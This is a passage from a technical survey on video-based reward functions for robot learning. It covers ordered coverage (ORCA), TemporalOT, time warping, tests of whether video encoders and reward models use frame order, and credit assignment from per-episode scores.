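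But a robot that holds one pose for 50 steps and the other for the next 50 scores as high as the runner. Zhu and colleagues call this treating a trajectory as a "bag of states". In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a demonstration that stays in one place for two frames and then moves to another. An attempt that moves there and comes back contains the same three frames, so it earns the same total. Huey and colleagues construct a similar case on a grid, where an agent is not penalized for visiting the subgoals in reverse.

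The reward at each step isn't Markov because the best pairing depends on the whole attempt. Fu and colleagues point out that the same action in the same state can earn different rewards depending on what the agent does later. So a reward can depend on every frame of an attempt and still ignore the order of the frames.

### Time warping and time windows

Dynamic time warping, which came from speech recognition, pairs the frames in order. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists its constraints. The pairing must begin with the first frame of each video and end with the last, and it may neither go backwards nor skip a frame. The lowest cost D of pairing the videos up to frames t and j is

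D(t, j) = d(t, j) + min{D(t−1, j−1), D(t−1, j), D(t, j−1)}

The method can pair any number of attempt frames with one demonstration frame, which lets it handle differences in speed. This also lets an agent stall at an intermediate subgoal and match it perfectly at every step until the end.

Fu and colleagues' TemporalOT keeps the equal shares of optimal transport but pairs two frames only if their positions in the videos are close (within 10 steps in the experiments). It also compares windows of three frames instead of single frames. On nine Meta-World tasks with two demonstrations each, agents trained this way succeeded in 61.1% of tests on average, compared with 35.9% for the best earlier transport method.

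The time window assumes that the agent and the demonstrator move at similar speeds. When Fu and colleagues kept only every second, third or fourth frame of the demonstrations, success on the basketball task fell from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%, respectively. They suggest that the shorter demonstrations also lost important frames, so the difference in speed may not explain the whole decline.

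An invented example in a corridor shows how all three rules can go wrong. The demonstrator hurried at the end, so the four demonstration frames are at cells 0, 1, 2 and 6. The agent moves at most one cell per step and has eight steps. The table gives the total distance between paired frames, so lower is better. The TemporalOT result uses the narrowest window, which pairs the agent's first two steps with the first demonstration frame, the next two with the second, and so on.

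| Attempt | Cells | Optimal transport | Time warping | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Goes in reverse | 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 24 | 31 |
| Stalls at cell 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Moves slowly, never arrives | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Optimal transport gives the same score to an agent that finishes and one that goes in reverse. Time warping scores those two differently, but it gives the agent that finishes the same score as one that stalls. The stalled agent gets a single penalty of 4 because its last frame has to be paired with the demonstration's last frame. The agent that finishes gets the same total penalty for crossing the three cells that the demonstration skipped.

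TemporalOT gives the slow agent a higher score than the agent that finishes. The slow agent spends two steps on each of the first three subgoals, as the equal shares require, while the agent that finishes is ahead of this schedule. The other two rules also score the slow agent higher in this corridor. Huey and colleagues give grid examples of the ties and of the slow agent scoring higher under TemporalOT. They also saw slow behavior under TemporalOT in training, where an agent opened a door so slowly that it ran out of time.

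### Ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues propose a different rule, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment). It treats every demonstration frame as a subgoal and tracks how well the agent has covered them in order, at any pace. It first converts each distance into a number between 0 and 1:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(t, j))

They call P the probability that the agent occupies subgoal j at step t, but it is a rescaled similarity, not a measured frequency. The parameter λ sets how quickly P falls with distance.

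Let C(t, j) be the coverage of subgoals 1 to j by step t. For the first subgoal, it is the highest P so far. For later subgoals,

C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j)}

The first option in the brackets keeps whatever coverage the agent already had. The other multiplies the coverage of the earlier subgoals by how well the present frame matches subgoal j. A perfect match with subgoal 3 is therefore worth little if the agent hasn't been to subgoal 2. With N demonstration frames, the reward is

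r(t) = C(t, N−1) · P(t, N)

Using C(t, N) alone would keep rewarding an agent that reached the final subgoal and then left, because coverage never falls. Multiplying it by the current P means the agent has to stay there to keep getting the reward.

In an example with three subgoals, P is 0.9 for the subgoal the agent occupies and 0.1 for the other two. One agent visits the subgoals in order, and another visits them in reverse.

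| Attempt | Step | Subgoal occupied | C(t, 1) | C(t, 2) | P(t, 3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 1 | First | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| In order | 2 | Second | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| In order | 3 | Third | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| In reverse | 1 | Third | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| In reverse | 2 | Second | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| In reverse | 3 | First | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

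The totals are 0.819 for the attempt in order and 0.027 for the attempt in reverse. At the last step of the reverse attempt, coverage of the first subgoal rises to 0.9, but the agent would have to visit the second subgoal again to benefit. Optimal transport scores the two attempts alike because each frame has an equally good match in both.

ORCA also ranks the corridor attempts correctly. If P is exp(−distance in cells), the agent that finishes earns 2.57, the slow one 0.23, the stalled one 0.11 and the reversed one 0.002.

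The rule also handles the red and green buttons. In this example, the demonstration shows home, red, home, green, home, and the values are again 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that presses the buttons in this order earns 0.590 at its last step, while one that presses green first earns 0.066. Both agents are at home then, so the difference comes entirely from the recorded coverage.

Huey and colleagues state two propositions about the reward. Under the ordering proposition, if two attempts occupy subgoal j at step t and differ only in whether they have already occupied subgoal j−1, the attempt that has done so earns more at step t. Under the coverage proposition, if two agents are at subgoal j−1 and neither has been closer to subgoal j before, an agent that moves towards subgoal j earns more at that step than one that stays.

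The coverage proposition needs a further condition. Its proof shows that coverage of subgoal j rises, but the reward also depends on how closely the current frame resembles the final one. In the button demonstration, the agent starts at home, where the demonstration also ends. Staying there would keep its reward at about 0.007, but moving to the red button lowers it to about 0.001 at that step. The full sequence still has the higher return, 0.73 against 0.04 for staying at home throughout, but the initial drop could deter an agent that is still learning.

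### Results with misaligned demonstrations

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-World tasks with one demonstration each. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. They embedded the frames with ResNet50, a network trained on labelled photographs rather than video. They measured how many steps the agent spent in a successful state, as a fraction of the expert's number. The table gives averages over the ten tasks and the results for demonstrations at normal speed.

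| Reward | Misaligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA after TemporalOT pretraining | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Threshold rule | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| RoboCLIP | Failed on every task | 0.05 |

ORCA's lead with misaligned demonstrations is large but uneven. Five tasks account for about 90% of its total, and it scored 0.04 or less on pushing a cylinder, inserting a block and playing basketball. The threshold rule, which resembles a simple reward machine, moves on to the next subgoal when similarity to the current one passes 0.90. Even this rule did better than TemporalOT when the speeds differed.

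RoboCLIP's score was nearly as poor with aligned demonstrations, so differences in speed can't be the main reason for its failure. Huey and colleagues had to train the RoboCLIP agents with a different learning algorithm, which makes the comparison less exact.

With aligned demonstrations, plain optimal transport came fairly close to ORCA even though it ignores order. The tasks make this less surprising, because many of the wrong orders that the reward wouldn't penalize are physically impossible. For example, an arm can't push a door open before reaching it.

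The other experiment used a simulated humanoid that had to stand and move its arms into four positions, such as raising the left arm. There was no expert to film, so Huey and colleagues drew ten frames between the starting pose and the final one. The robot couldn't follow these frames at an even pace without losing its balance. Agents were successful for an average of 6.55 of 120 steps with TemporalOT, about 63 with ORCA alone, and 43.3 with ORCA after pretraining with TemporalOT. Pretraining lowered the result because TemporalOT had taught the agents almost nothing useful.

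The score of 43.3 is about three times the 14.67 that plain optimal transport reached in the paper's full results. The paper describes it as 6.6 times the best frame-matching method, but that figure uses a baseline of 6.55. RoboCLIP reached 11.94.

The humanoid also needed a better image encoder than ResNet50. Ready-made encoders gave such noisy distances that training failed no matter which rule converted the distances into rewards. Huey and colleagues therefore trained a network on about 9,000 simulator images to predict the positions of the robot's joints, and measured distance between those predictions. They also added a reward for staying upright, computed from the simulator's state.

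In both experiments, success meant reaching a state: a button pressed, a door open, an arm raised. The experiments show that ORCA handles uneven timing, but they don't test a goal like pressing the two buttons in order, where an attempt in the wrong order ends in the same state. The evidence that ORCA enforces order in such cases comes from its formula.

### The stick and the missed handle

ORCA's own failures mostly involve partial credit. When the task was to push a bottle with a stick, agents trained with ORCA alone on the aligned demonstration went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. The gripper started close enough to the stick to partly cover the early subgoals, and the agents then got high coverage for the pushing. Pretraining with TemporalOT fixed this because it made the agents spend time on each subgoal before ORCA taught them to move faster.

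The settings penalize such shortcuts only lightly. In Meta-World, Huey and colleagues used cosine distance with λ = 1. Two embeddings at right angles are a distance of 1 apart, which gives P = 0.37, so missing a subgoal that completely would cut the later rewards to about a third. A picture of the gripper near the stick is much closer than that to a picture of the gripper holding it, so failing to grasp the stick would reduce the later rewards less. A larger λ would penalize misses more, but the product over a long demonstration would then be close to zero for almost any attempt, leaving the agent little to learn from.

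When ORCA agents failed on demonstrations with pauses or sudden changes of speed, they usually followed the general movement but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that the distance between frames depends more on the arm than on small objects. Fu and colleagues saw the same problem with TemporalOT in a task where the arm has to put a brown block into a hole. The agent copied the arm's path but left the block behind, probably because the block's colour was close to the table's. Enforcing the order of frames can't correct this, because the encoder produces similar representations for frames with and without the block.

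### Later versions

The most direct successor, *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026), uses ORCA to compare segments of a robot's attempts. A policy trained on a few demonstrations first collects many attempts, which are cut into segments. The method prefers the segment in which the ORCA score rises more. Comparing summed scores instead would have favoured segments from late in an attempt, when the score is already high. The policy then learns from these preferences with no human labels. On a set of long manipulation tasks, it did better than policies trained further by ordinary imitation.

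They also score each segment against several demonstrations and keep the best score. A robot can therefore follow one demonstrator at first and another later, without the blending that averaging demonstrations may have caused in RoboCLIP.

Other recent methods check order only over a short stretch. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of time warping to compare the robot's last few frames with the best-matching part of one demonstration. This reward needs only past frames, so it is available immediately. In simulation it clearly beat a reward based on the similarity of single frames. But it has the same weakness as time warping, because a robot that stands still in any demonstrated position matches that frame perfectly.

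Zhang and colleagues also had the robot copy the demonstrator's actions, which encourages it to move. On three real tasks with changing target positions, the full method succeeded in 80.0% of trials. Imitating the demonstration and the robot's own successful attempts, without any reward learning, succeeded in 68.3%, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.144). The real-robot results are therefore weak evidence that the reward itself helps.

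For walking, checking a short stretch of movement may be enough, because no stride has to come first. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport to match a short piece of the agent's movement to several randomly chosen pieces of a demonstration. It gives the most weight to the best match, because otherwise an agent with its left foot forward might have to match a piece that begins with the right. It compares pairs of successive states, so the comparison includes the direction of movement. The method isn't yet a reward from video, because it works on the simulator's states and needs a simulator that can compute how each action changes the outcome.

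### What it costs to put the order in the rule

*Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* (2019) had already suggested that imposing the order of subgoals explicitly may work better than relying on a network to learn it. ORCA applies this idea to video rewards. Its image encoder can't represent "before" or "after", but its reward can distinguish red-then-green from green-then-red. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses optimal transport to match whole clips embedded by a video model. The matching rule compares only whole-clip embeddings, so any information about order within a clip has to come from the encoder.

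ORCA takes both the subgoals and their order from the demonstration. Every frame counts as a subgoal, including any that show a detour or a pose the robot can't reach. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that the policy will fail if the demonstration contains a subgoal it can never achieve. The frames also have to be comparable with the robot's own, which is difficult if the demonstrator is a person in another kitchen.

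Because ORCA tolerates differences in timing, it also cannot express some goals. An agent that reaches the final subgoal sooner collects its reward for longer, so a demonstration of opening a drawer slowly teaches the robot to open it quickly. Extra movements lower the total reward only by delaying the final subgoal. If the robot swings a cup over a laptop between two subgoals, its coverage stays the same.

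The policy needs some record of progress too. Huey and colleagues gave theirs the fraction of the episode that had passed, and found that this let it estimate future rewards reasonably well. But elapsed time doesn't show which subgoals the agent has covered, and Huey and colleagues leave better solutions to future work.

Finally, the rule can't be applied if the goal is only a sentence, because "Press red, then green" doesn't supply a series of frames to compare with the robot's. In principle, a designer could write a caption for each subgoal and replace P with CLIP's similarity to the captions. But the designer would then have to split the task into visible steps and order them, much as someone does when building a reward machine.

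## Whether video models notice the order of events

ORCA enforces order with a rule, but RoboCLIP's score for the whole video depends on what its encoder learned. Tests since 2022 suggest that many video encoders make little use of frame order, even when they receive every frame.

### Strong results from single frames

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained a model to match videos with text using one randomly chosen frame from each video. At test time the model received 12 or more frames, with no information about their order. On DiDeMo, it ranked the right video first 53.9% of the time. CLIP4Clip, a version of CLIP adapted to video, reached 42.8% after training on 64 frames per video. On MSR-VTT the two models scored almost the same, 41.5% and 42.0% respectively.

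A model can evidently do well on these benchmarks without following events over time. This also weakens Thoker and colleagues' case that richer captions improve temporal understanding, because it relied on results from DiDeMo.

Lei and colleagues then built a search test from the Something-Something labels, leaving out object names. Given "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", a model has to find a matching clip among 2,088. After training on the dataset, the single-frame model got 42.0% right. A version with two extra layers that received four frames, with their positions marked, got 77.0%. Some of the difference may come from training on more frames rather than from their order, but video models can clearly learn more about actions when the task requires it.

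### Before and after

Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023) ran a more direct test in *Test of Time*. They generated 180 video-caption pairs in which two coloured shapes appear one after the other. If the right caption was "A red circle appears before a yellow circle", the wrong one was "A yellow circle appears before a red circle". Both captions contain the same words and mention everything in the video.

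Seven video-text models chose the caption with the right order of events 46% to 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In a control task, where each video showed a single event, six of the models chose correctly at least 87% of the time. Those six could therefore recognize the shapes but could not match their order to the caption. The seventh, CLIP4Clip, also failed the control task, so its result doesn't show whether order was the problem.

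VideoCLIP, one of the six, is closely related to RoboCLIP's encoder because it takes S3D's output as input and was trained on HowTo100M. It scored 87.1% on the control and 51.1% on order. Bagad and colleagues also joined pairs of clips from real videos and described them with "before" or "after". On four such datasets, VideoCLIP chose the caption with the right order 47% to 54% of the time. *InstrAct* (2026) reports that an encoder trained on HowTo100M with Miech and colleagues' method also did poorly on action sequences where order matters.

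The training method probably explains much of this. In contrastive training, the encoder only has to match a clip to its own caption rather than to the captions of other clips in the batch. If a clip shows someone opening a drawer and the other captions describe a football match and a dog in a garden, recognizing the drawer is enough. The encoder would need the direction of movement only if the batch also contained a caption like "closing a drawer", which is rare in a random batch of web clips. Bagad and colleagues suggest that models don't need to learn order when batches lack such closely related captions.

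To test this, they trained VideoCLIP further on joined clips and included the swapped caption among the wrong answers. Its accuracy at identifying the correct order rose from 49.6% to 85.7% on ActivityNet, a dataset of human activities, and from 48.1% to 66.5% on TEMPO, which uses clips from DiDeMo. After similar training without the swapped captions, accuracy was only 59.7% on ActivityNet and 46.5% on TEMPO.

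This training didn't change S3D. VideoCLIP receives a sequence of S3D outputs, and its later layers learned to use their order. RoboCLIP averages S3D's output into a single embedding, so a similar fix would have to come before the averaging.

Order was also harder to learn when the two events were close together in time. The average gap was 58.8 seconds in ActivityNet and 6.4 seconds in TEMPO. Bagad and colleagues suggest that widely separated events are easier to order because the scene has often changed between them. The order in which a robot presses two buttons is therefore likely to be hard to learn if the presses are only a few seconds apart and the background stays the same.

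### What averaging removes

Some encoders lose the order in their last step, when they average the frame embeddings. Bagad and Zisserman measured the loss with their pairs of opposite actions from Something-Something. A simple classifier told the two actions apart 53.5% of the time when trained on averaged CLIP embeddings and 71.6% of the time when trained on the same embeddings in sequence. For InternVideo2.5, a much larger video model, accuracy was 55.8% with outputs averaged over time and 80.0% with outputs in sequence.

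If the reward is a plain dot product, averaging also undoes the difference between scoring frames and scoring the video. Let f be the frame encoder, T the number of frames and d the embedding of the goal. The score is then

d · v = (1/T) Σₜ d · f(frame t)

This is the undiscounted sum of the per-frame rewards, divided by a constant and given at the end. The runner again does best by holding its highest-scoring pose.

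Cosine similarity behaves differently because it divides by the length of the average embedding. Suppose the embeddings of a stride's two poses lie 20 degrees on either side of the goal's embedding. A robot that holds either pose scores cos 20°, or 0.94. One that spends equal time in both scores 1.00, because its average embedding points in the same direction as the goal's. A score that ignores order can therefore rank running above standing still, but it also gives 1.00 to a robot that holds one pose for 50 steps and the other for the next 50.

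Other encoders combine information across frames before averaging, so the average can still depend on order. Bagad and Zisserman's classifier reached 80.4% on the Something-Something pairs using averaged outputs from V-JEPA, a video model trained without captions. But when *DisMo* projected V-JEPA's embeddings into two dimensions without using labels, forward and reversed videos didn't separate, even for irreversible actions.

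Both results can be true. A classifier trained to tell opening from closing can use only the small part of the embedding that records direction, while a map mainly shows the largest differences between videos. Cosine similarity with a fixed goal also counts every part of the embedding, with no training to emphasize direction. A good result from a trained classifier therefore doesn't show that a ready-made similarity score will use the same information.

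### Reversed clips in recent encoders

*Reversed in Time* (2024) introduced RTime, a benchmark that pairs each clip with its reversed copy and gives each a human-written caption. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) used RTime to test Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an encoder built from a generative video-language model. When the model searched only the forward clips, its first choice was right 89.5% of the time. This fell to 55.5% when the reversed copies were added to the candidates. When the model chose only between a clip and its reversal, it was right 62.8% of the time.

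The embeddings show why. A clip and its reversed copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, while their captions were much further apart. Let v and v′ be the embeddings of the clip and its reversal, and t and t′ those of their captions, all of length 1. Summed over the two captions, the right video's advantage over the wrong one is

(v − v′) · (t − t′)

Oyama and colleagues found that v − v′ had an average length of 0.29 and t − t′ an average length of 0.67. The two differences were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.089. Multiplying the three averages gives about 0.017, or roughly 0.009 per caption. A caption that describes the right direction therefore raises the right video's score very little, and a slight change in what the camera shows could easily affect the score more.

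For more than a third of the captions, the reversed clip scored higher. A reward based on one of those captions would favour doing the action backwards.

*Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025) compared many more encoders. Given a caption such as "opening door", each encoder ranked clips of that action and its opposite. The table gives their ranking scores, where random ranking would score 50.

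| Encoder | Something-Something | EPIC-KITCHENS | Charades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frames averaged | 52.0 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 50.1 | 48.5 | 51.3 |
| InternVideo2 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 72.0 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| Tarsier2 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 60.5 |
| Tarsier2 after text training | 88.9 | 81.1 | 71.4 |

The first three have separate parts for pictures and text, like the encoders in most of the rewards described so far, and all three are near chance. The other three come from generative video-language models and do better.

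The training for the last row used 20,000 groups of three sentences and no video. In some groups, the wrong match described the opposite action. Since training on sentences alone improved the ranking of videos, Tarsier2 must already have been extracting some information about direction from the frames. Bagad and Zisserman attribute part of the gain to a smaller systematic offset between video and text embeddings.

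The same training can damage other abilities. When Oyama and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-Embedding, average accuracy on six ordinary video searches fell from 58.4% to 44.8%. Their own method pushes each clip away from its reversed copy while keeping all embeddings close to their original values. Average search accuracy stayed at 58.4% with this method. Accuracy in choosing between a clip and its reversal rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, so the encoder still chose the wrong direction 28% of the time.

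### Reward models for generated video

In October 2026, Li, He and colleagues ran a large reordering test (*IsoVRBench*) on reward models that judge AI-generated videos, not robots. Developers use these models' scores to train better video generators. Li and colleagues made 8,000 pairs of videos that differ in a controlled way, so they knew which video in each pair was better without asking people to label every pair.

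The shuffle test cut each five-second video into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place. It used the 1,000 videos with the most movement, since reordering a nearly still scene changes little. The frame-hold test kept 8 to 12 frames from each video and repeated each one until the next kept frame, which made the movement stutter. In both tests, the altered video contained only frames from the original.

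The table shows how often some of the models scored the original higher. Chance is 50%. The last row comes from people who compared 45 pairs of each kind.

| Judge | Frames received | Shuffled | Held frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 10 | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 48 | 54.2% | 34.9% |
| PickScore | 6 | 45.0% | 54.2% |
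| People | Whole video | 100% | 93% |

VideoReward was the best of nine reward models on the shuffle test, and six of the nine were at or below chance. That count treats a tie as a wrong answer, which penalizes models with coarse scores. When ties are excluded, four were below chance. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B are general models that Li and colleagues prompted to act as judges. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its result doesn't show what the newest models can do.

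Going from four frames to the most each model could take raised average accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points on held frames and 1.5 on shuffled ones. On the shuffle test, VideoReward improved by 16.9 points, to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each got worse by more than 6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that closely spaced frames make repeats easier to detect, whereas detecting a shuffle requires relating frames that are far apart in time.

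Training on such pairs had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on 160,000 pairs, and the models scored 84.9% and 89.5% on shuffled videos made from new prompts. Existing models therefore score low more because of their training than because of a fixed limit of video models. But the training and the test used the same kinds of alteration, so the gain might not carry over to other changes of order.

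Li and colleagues also used the new reward models to train a video generator. People preferred the results. One of the new generators won 55.4% of its comparisons, while the one trained with VideoReward won 43.3%. But both generators trained with the new reward models did worse than the original in the motion-order category of VBench-2.0, a benchmark for generated video. They scored 17.7% and 13.8%, compared with 19.9% for the original.

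One possible reason is that a shuffled video has visible jumps where the segments meet. A model can learn to penalize the jumps without learning which event should come first. A robot that presses green before red moves as smoothly as one that presses them in the right order, so even a perfect score on the shuffle test would not show that a reward model can tell the two robots apart.

### What a reordering test measures

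The choice of frames probably also affected PickScore's result. PickScore scores frames independently, so the original and the shuffled video would tie if it scored every frame. But it receives six frames per video, and rearranging the segments probably changes which six. Choosing the frames before rearranging them would measure sensitivity to order alone.

Existing benchmarks described as "temporal" don't measure the same thing as tests on shuffled videos. TemporalBench shows a model one video and asks it to choose between captions that differ in a detail, and a video counts only if the model answers every question about it correctly. VideoReward ranked first of nine reward models on TemporalBench, TempCompass and shuffled videos. But Li and colleagues found that the models' rankings on the two benchmarks correlated only weakly with their ranking on shuffled videos (0.37 and 0.28), and correlations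 this small could be due to chance with so few models. Results on TempCompass correlated much more strongly (0.80) with the models' ability to notice a changed detail in the prompt.

Rahman found large differences between question types in *TempCompass*. On questions that ask which action a video shows, models were right about half the time even with blank frames, compared with 29% by chance, and shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point. On questions about how an object's appearance changes, shuffling lowered accuracy by 37 points. Generative models such as Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 therefore use order on some questions.

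Video models don't all get the order of events from the same source. Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 both attach a position code to each frame. Rahman reversed the frames but left the codes running forward. Qwen3-VL tended to describe the reversed event, while Molmo2 described the original one. If a tester shuffled the frames but kept each frame's original code, Molmo2 might appear to ignore order when it was reading the order from the codes.

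When Rahman reversed the codes as well, so that the input was an ordinary backwards video, six of seven models showed another bias. Between 59% and 75% of their wrong answers described the event running forward, compared with about 37% expected from random errors. A robot rewarded by such a model might get credit for the usual action when it had done the opposite.

A model's accuracy may stay the same after shuffling because the model ignores order or because the question doesn't depend on it. If a question asks whether a glass broke, the broken glass is visible whatever the order of the frames. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, warn that shuffling the frames doesn't prove that the right answer can no longer be found.

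They trained four open models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known correct one. They tested the models with frames in order, shuffled frames and no frames. With frames in order, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 37.1% to 41.9% on questions about simulated collisions. It improved from 40.0% to 42.9% with shuffled frames and from 17.1% to 27.6% with no frames. Part of the improvement evidently came from guessing or formatting answers better.

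Across the study's tests, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered frames included zero. The intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so the study could have missed an advantage of several points. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, gained a 12.4-point advantage from ordered frames on the collision questions. But rewarding right answers doesn't reliably teach a model to use order, at least when it can find many of them without using order.

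Reversing the clips gives clearer results when the reversed clip shows the opposite action. Oyama and colleagues compared their trained encoder with the original one on normal clips and then on the same clips played backwards, keeping the captions the same. If the encoder had learned to use order, its score should rise on the normal clips and fall on the reversed ones. They calculate the share of the gain that depends on order as

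(gain on normal clips − gain on reversed clips) / (2 × gain on normal clips)

On Charades, the gain on normal clips was 10.7 points and the share was 77%, which implies that the score on reversed clips fell by about 6 points. On the Something-Something labels without objects, the encoder gained 29.5 points but the share was 29%, so its score on reversed clips must have risen by about 12 points, even though many of those clips no longer showed the action in the caption. Without the reversed clips, the larger gain would have looked like better evidence that the encoder had learned about time.

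### An unordered set of frames

We can think of an attempt's score as having one part that depends on which frames appear in the video and another that depends on their order. If the part that depends on order is small, the agent can raise its score most easily by changing which frames appear. A whole-trajectory reward then behaves much like a score for an unordered set of frames, even though its form could express goals that depend on order.

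A reward that ignores the order of frames can still train a robot to open a drawer, but not to press a red button before a green one when both orders produce the same frames. RoboCLIP's tasks all had a visible end state, so success on them is not evidence that the reward uses order.

Most of the evidence so far comes from matching videos with text, but a demonstration video may convey motion better than a caption. A demonstration goes through the same encoder as the attempt, so any information about direction that the encoder retains can affect the score. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding, that information was almost at right angles to the difference between the captions, so it did little to help match a video to the right caption.

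Oyama and colleagues' figures suggest that if the demonstration is a clip from their test, an exact copy scores 1.00 and a reversed copy about 0.95. The gap, roughly 0.05, is more than five times the average advantage from a caption. RoboCLIP's imitation of a demonstrator's style also fits this argument, though single frames could explain it too.

However, the gap is largest for an exact copy, and real attempts differ from the demonstration in many ways. *SemanticMoments* (Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well video encoders match motion when appearance changes. Each of its 250 synthetic examples has a reference video, a second with the same motion but a different look, and a third with the same look but a different motion. Existing encoders often failed to match the two videos that shared a motion. In a smaller experiment with four walking sequences, changing only the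 visual style shifted the embeddings noticeably.

Adding the variance and skewness of each image feature over time to its average improved the matching of motion, but none of these statistics depends on the order of the frames. A feature that takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1 has the same average, variance and skewness as one that takes the values 1, 0, 0, 0. If the encoder processes each frame separately, the new embedding is therefore identical for an opening drawer and a closing one.

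A bias towards appearance may also matter less for a reward than for a search. All of a robot's attempts usually show the same arm, room and camera angle. If the demonstration took place in another kitchen, the mismatch lowers every attempt's score by a similar amount and barely affects how the attempts rank. Differences in appearance that the agent controls, such as where the arm is or whether it hides the drawer, can still mislead it.

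The argument for demonstrations is therefore plausible, especially when the same robot performs the demonstration in the same place, but these results don't settle it. A direct test would start each episode with the drawer half open and train one agent on a demonstration of opening it and another on the same video played backwards. The demonstration would have to show the drawer open and shut for equal amounts of time, so that the end state doesn't reveal the goal. If the encoder ignores order, both agents would receive almost the same reward and should learn the same behavior.

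## From one score per episode to a reward at every step

RoboCLIP's agent would get only one score for 128 actions, even if the encoder registered the order of events perfectly. The agent has to work out which actions raised or lowered that score, a problem known as credit assignment. Two other methods, MVR and Video-Language Critic, turn video scores into a reward at every step. They differ in whether the order of events can still affect that reward.

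### What one number can teach

In the simplest case, an episode's score is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) analyses this case. Suppose a reach, a grasp and a swipe each have a fixed but unknown reward. An episode with a reach and a grasp scores 5, one with a reach and a swipe scores 2, and one with a grasp and a swipe scores 3. None of the rewards can be worked out from one score alone, but the three scores together give 2 for the reach, 3 for the grasp and 0 for the swipe. If the scores are noisy, least squares finds the rewards that fit them best.

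This takes many varied attempts. If the arm always reaches before it grasps, the scores can't be used to divide the credit between the two. Noise also adds up, so if 128 steps each add an independent random amount with the same variance, the total has 128 times that variance. Measuring the effect of one action from the totals then takes about 128 times as many attempts as measuring it from that action's own reward.

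Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many recorded attempts an agent needs if it learns only from a fixed set of them. With H steps per attempt and an allowed shortfall of ε in the return, the number grows as H⁴/ε². They attribute one factor of H to having a single score per attempt instead of a reward at every step, and prove that no algorithm can avoid that factor in the worst case.

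Learning can take far more attempts if the score isn't a sum. For a goal that counts as met only if every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that an agent may need on the order of 2ᴴ attempts, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is about a million. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap for agents that collect their own experience. In one family of two-step problems, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward if the agent gets one score per episode, but only as the square of that number if it gets a reward at each step.

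These are worst cases. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn efficiently even from one "good" or "bad" label per episode, if the labels follow a suitable model with unknown parameters.

However, dividing a score among the steps can lose information. Suppose pressing red then green scores 1, and pressing green then red scores 0. If f(A) is the reward for pressing red and f(B) is the reward for pressing green, the first attempt requires f(A) + f(B) = 1 and the second requires f(A) + f(B) = 0. Both can't hold, so least squares gives each attempt a total of ½.

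### How MVR spreads the score

MVR, which Luo and colleagues presented in March 2026, divides up video scores in a similar way, using a neural network. It renders one in nine training episodes as a video, from one of four sides chosen at random, and takes 64-frame segments from it. ViCLIP then scores how well each segment matches a sentence such as "a humanoid robot running".

The program then fits a function f that takes the simulator's state at a single moment and returns a number between −1 and 1. Because f doesn't need a picture, the agent can receive a reward at every step without further rendering.

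The fit uses comparisons between segments. Let ψ and ψ′ be the video scores of two segments, and let m and m′ be the averages of f over their states. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the two probabilities that the first segment is better are

P(video) = σ(ψ − ψ′)

P(state) = σ(m − m′)

and the training minimizes

−P(video) log P(state) − (1 − P(video)) log(1 − P(state))

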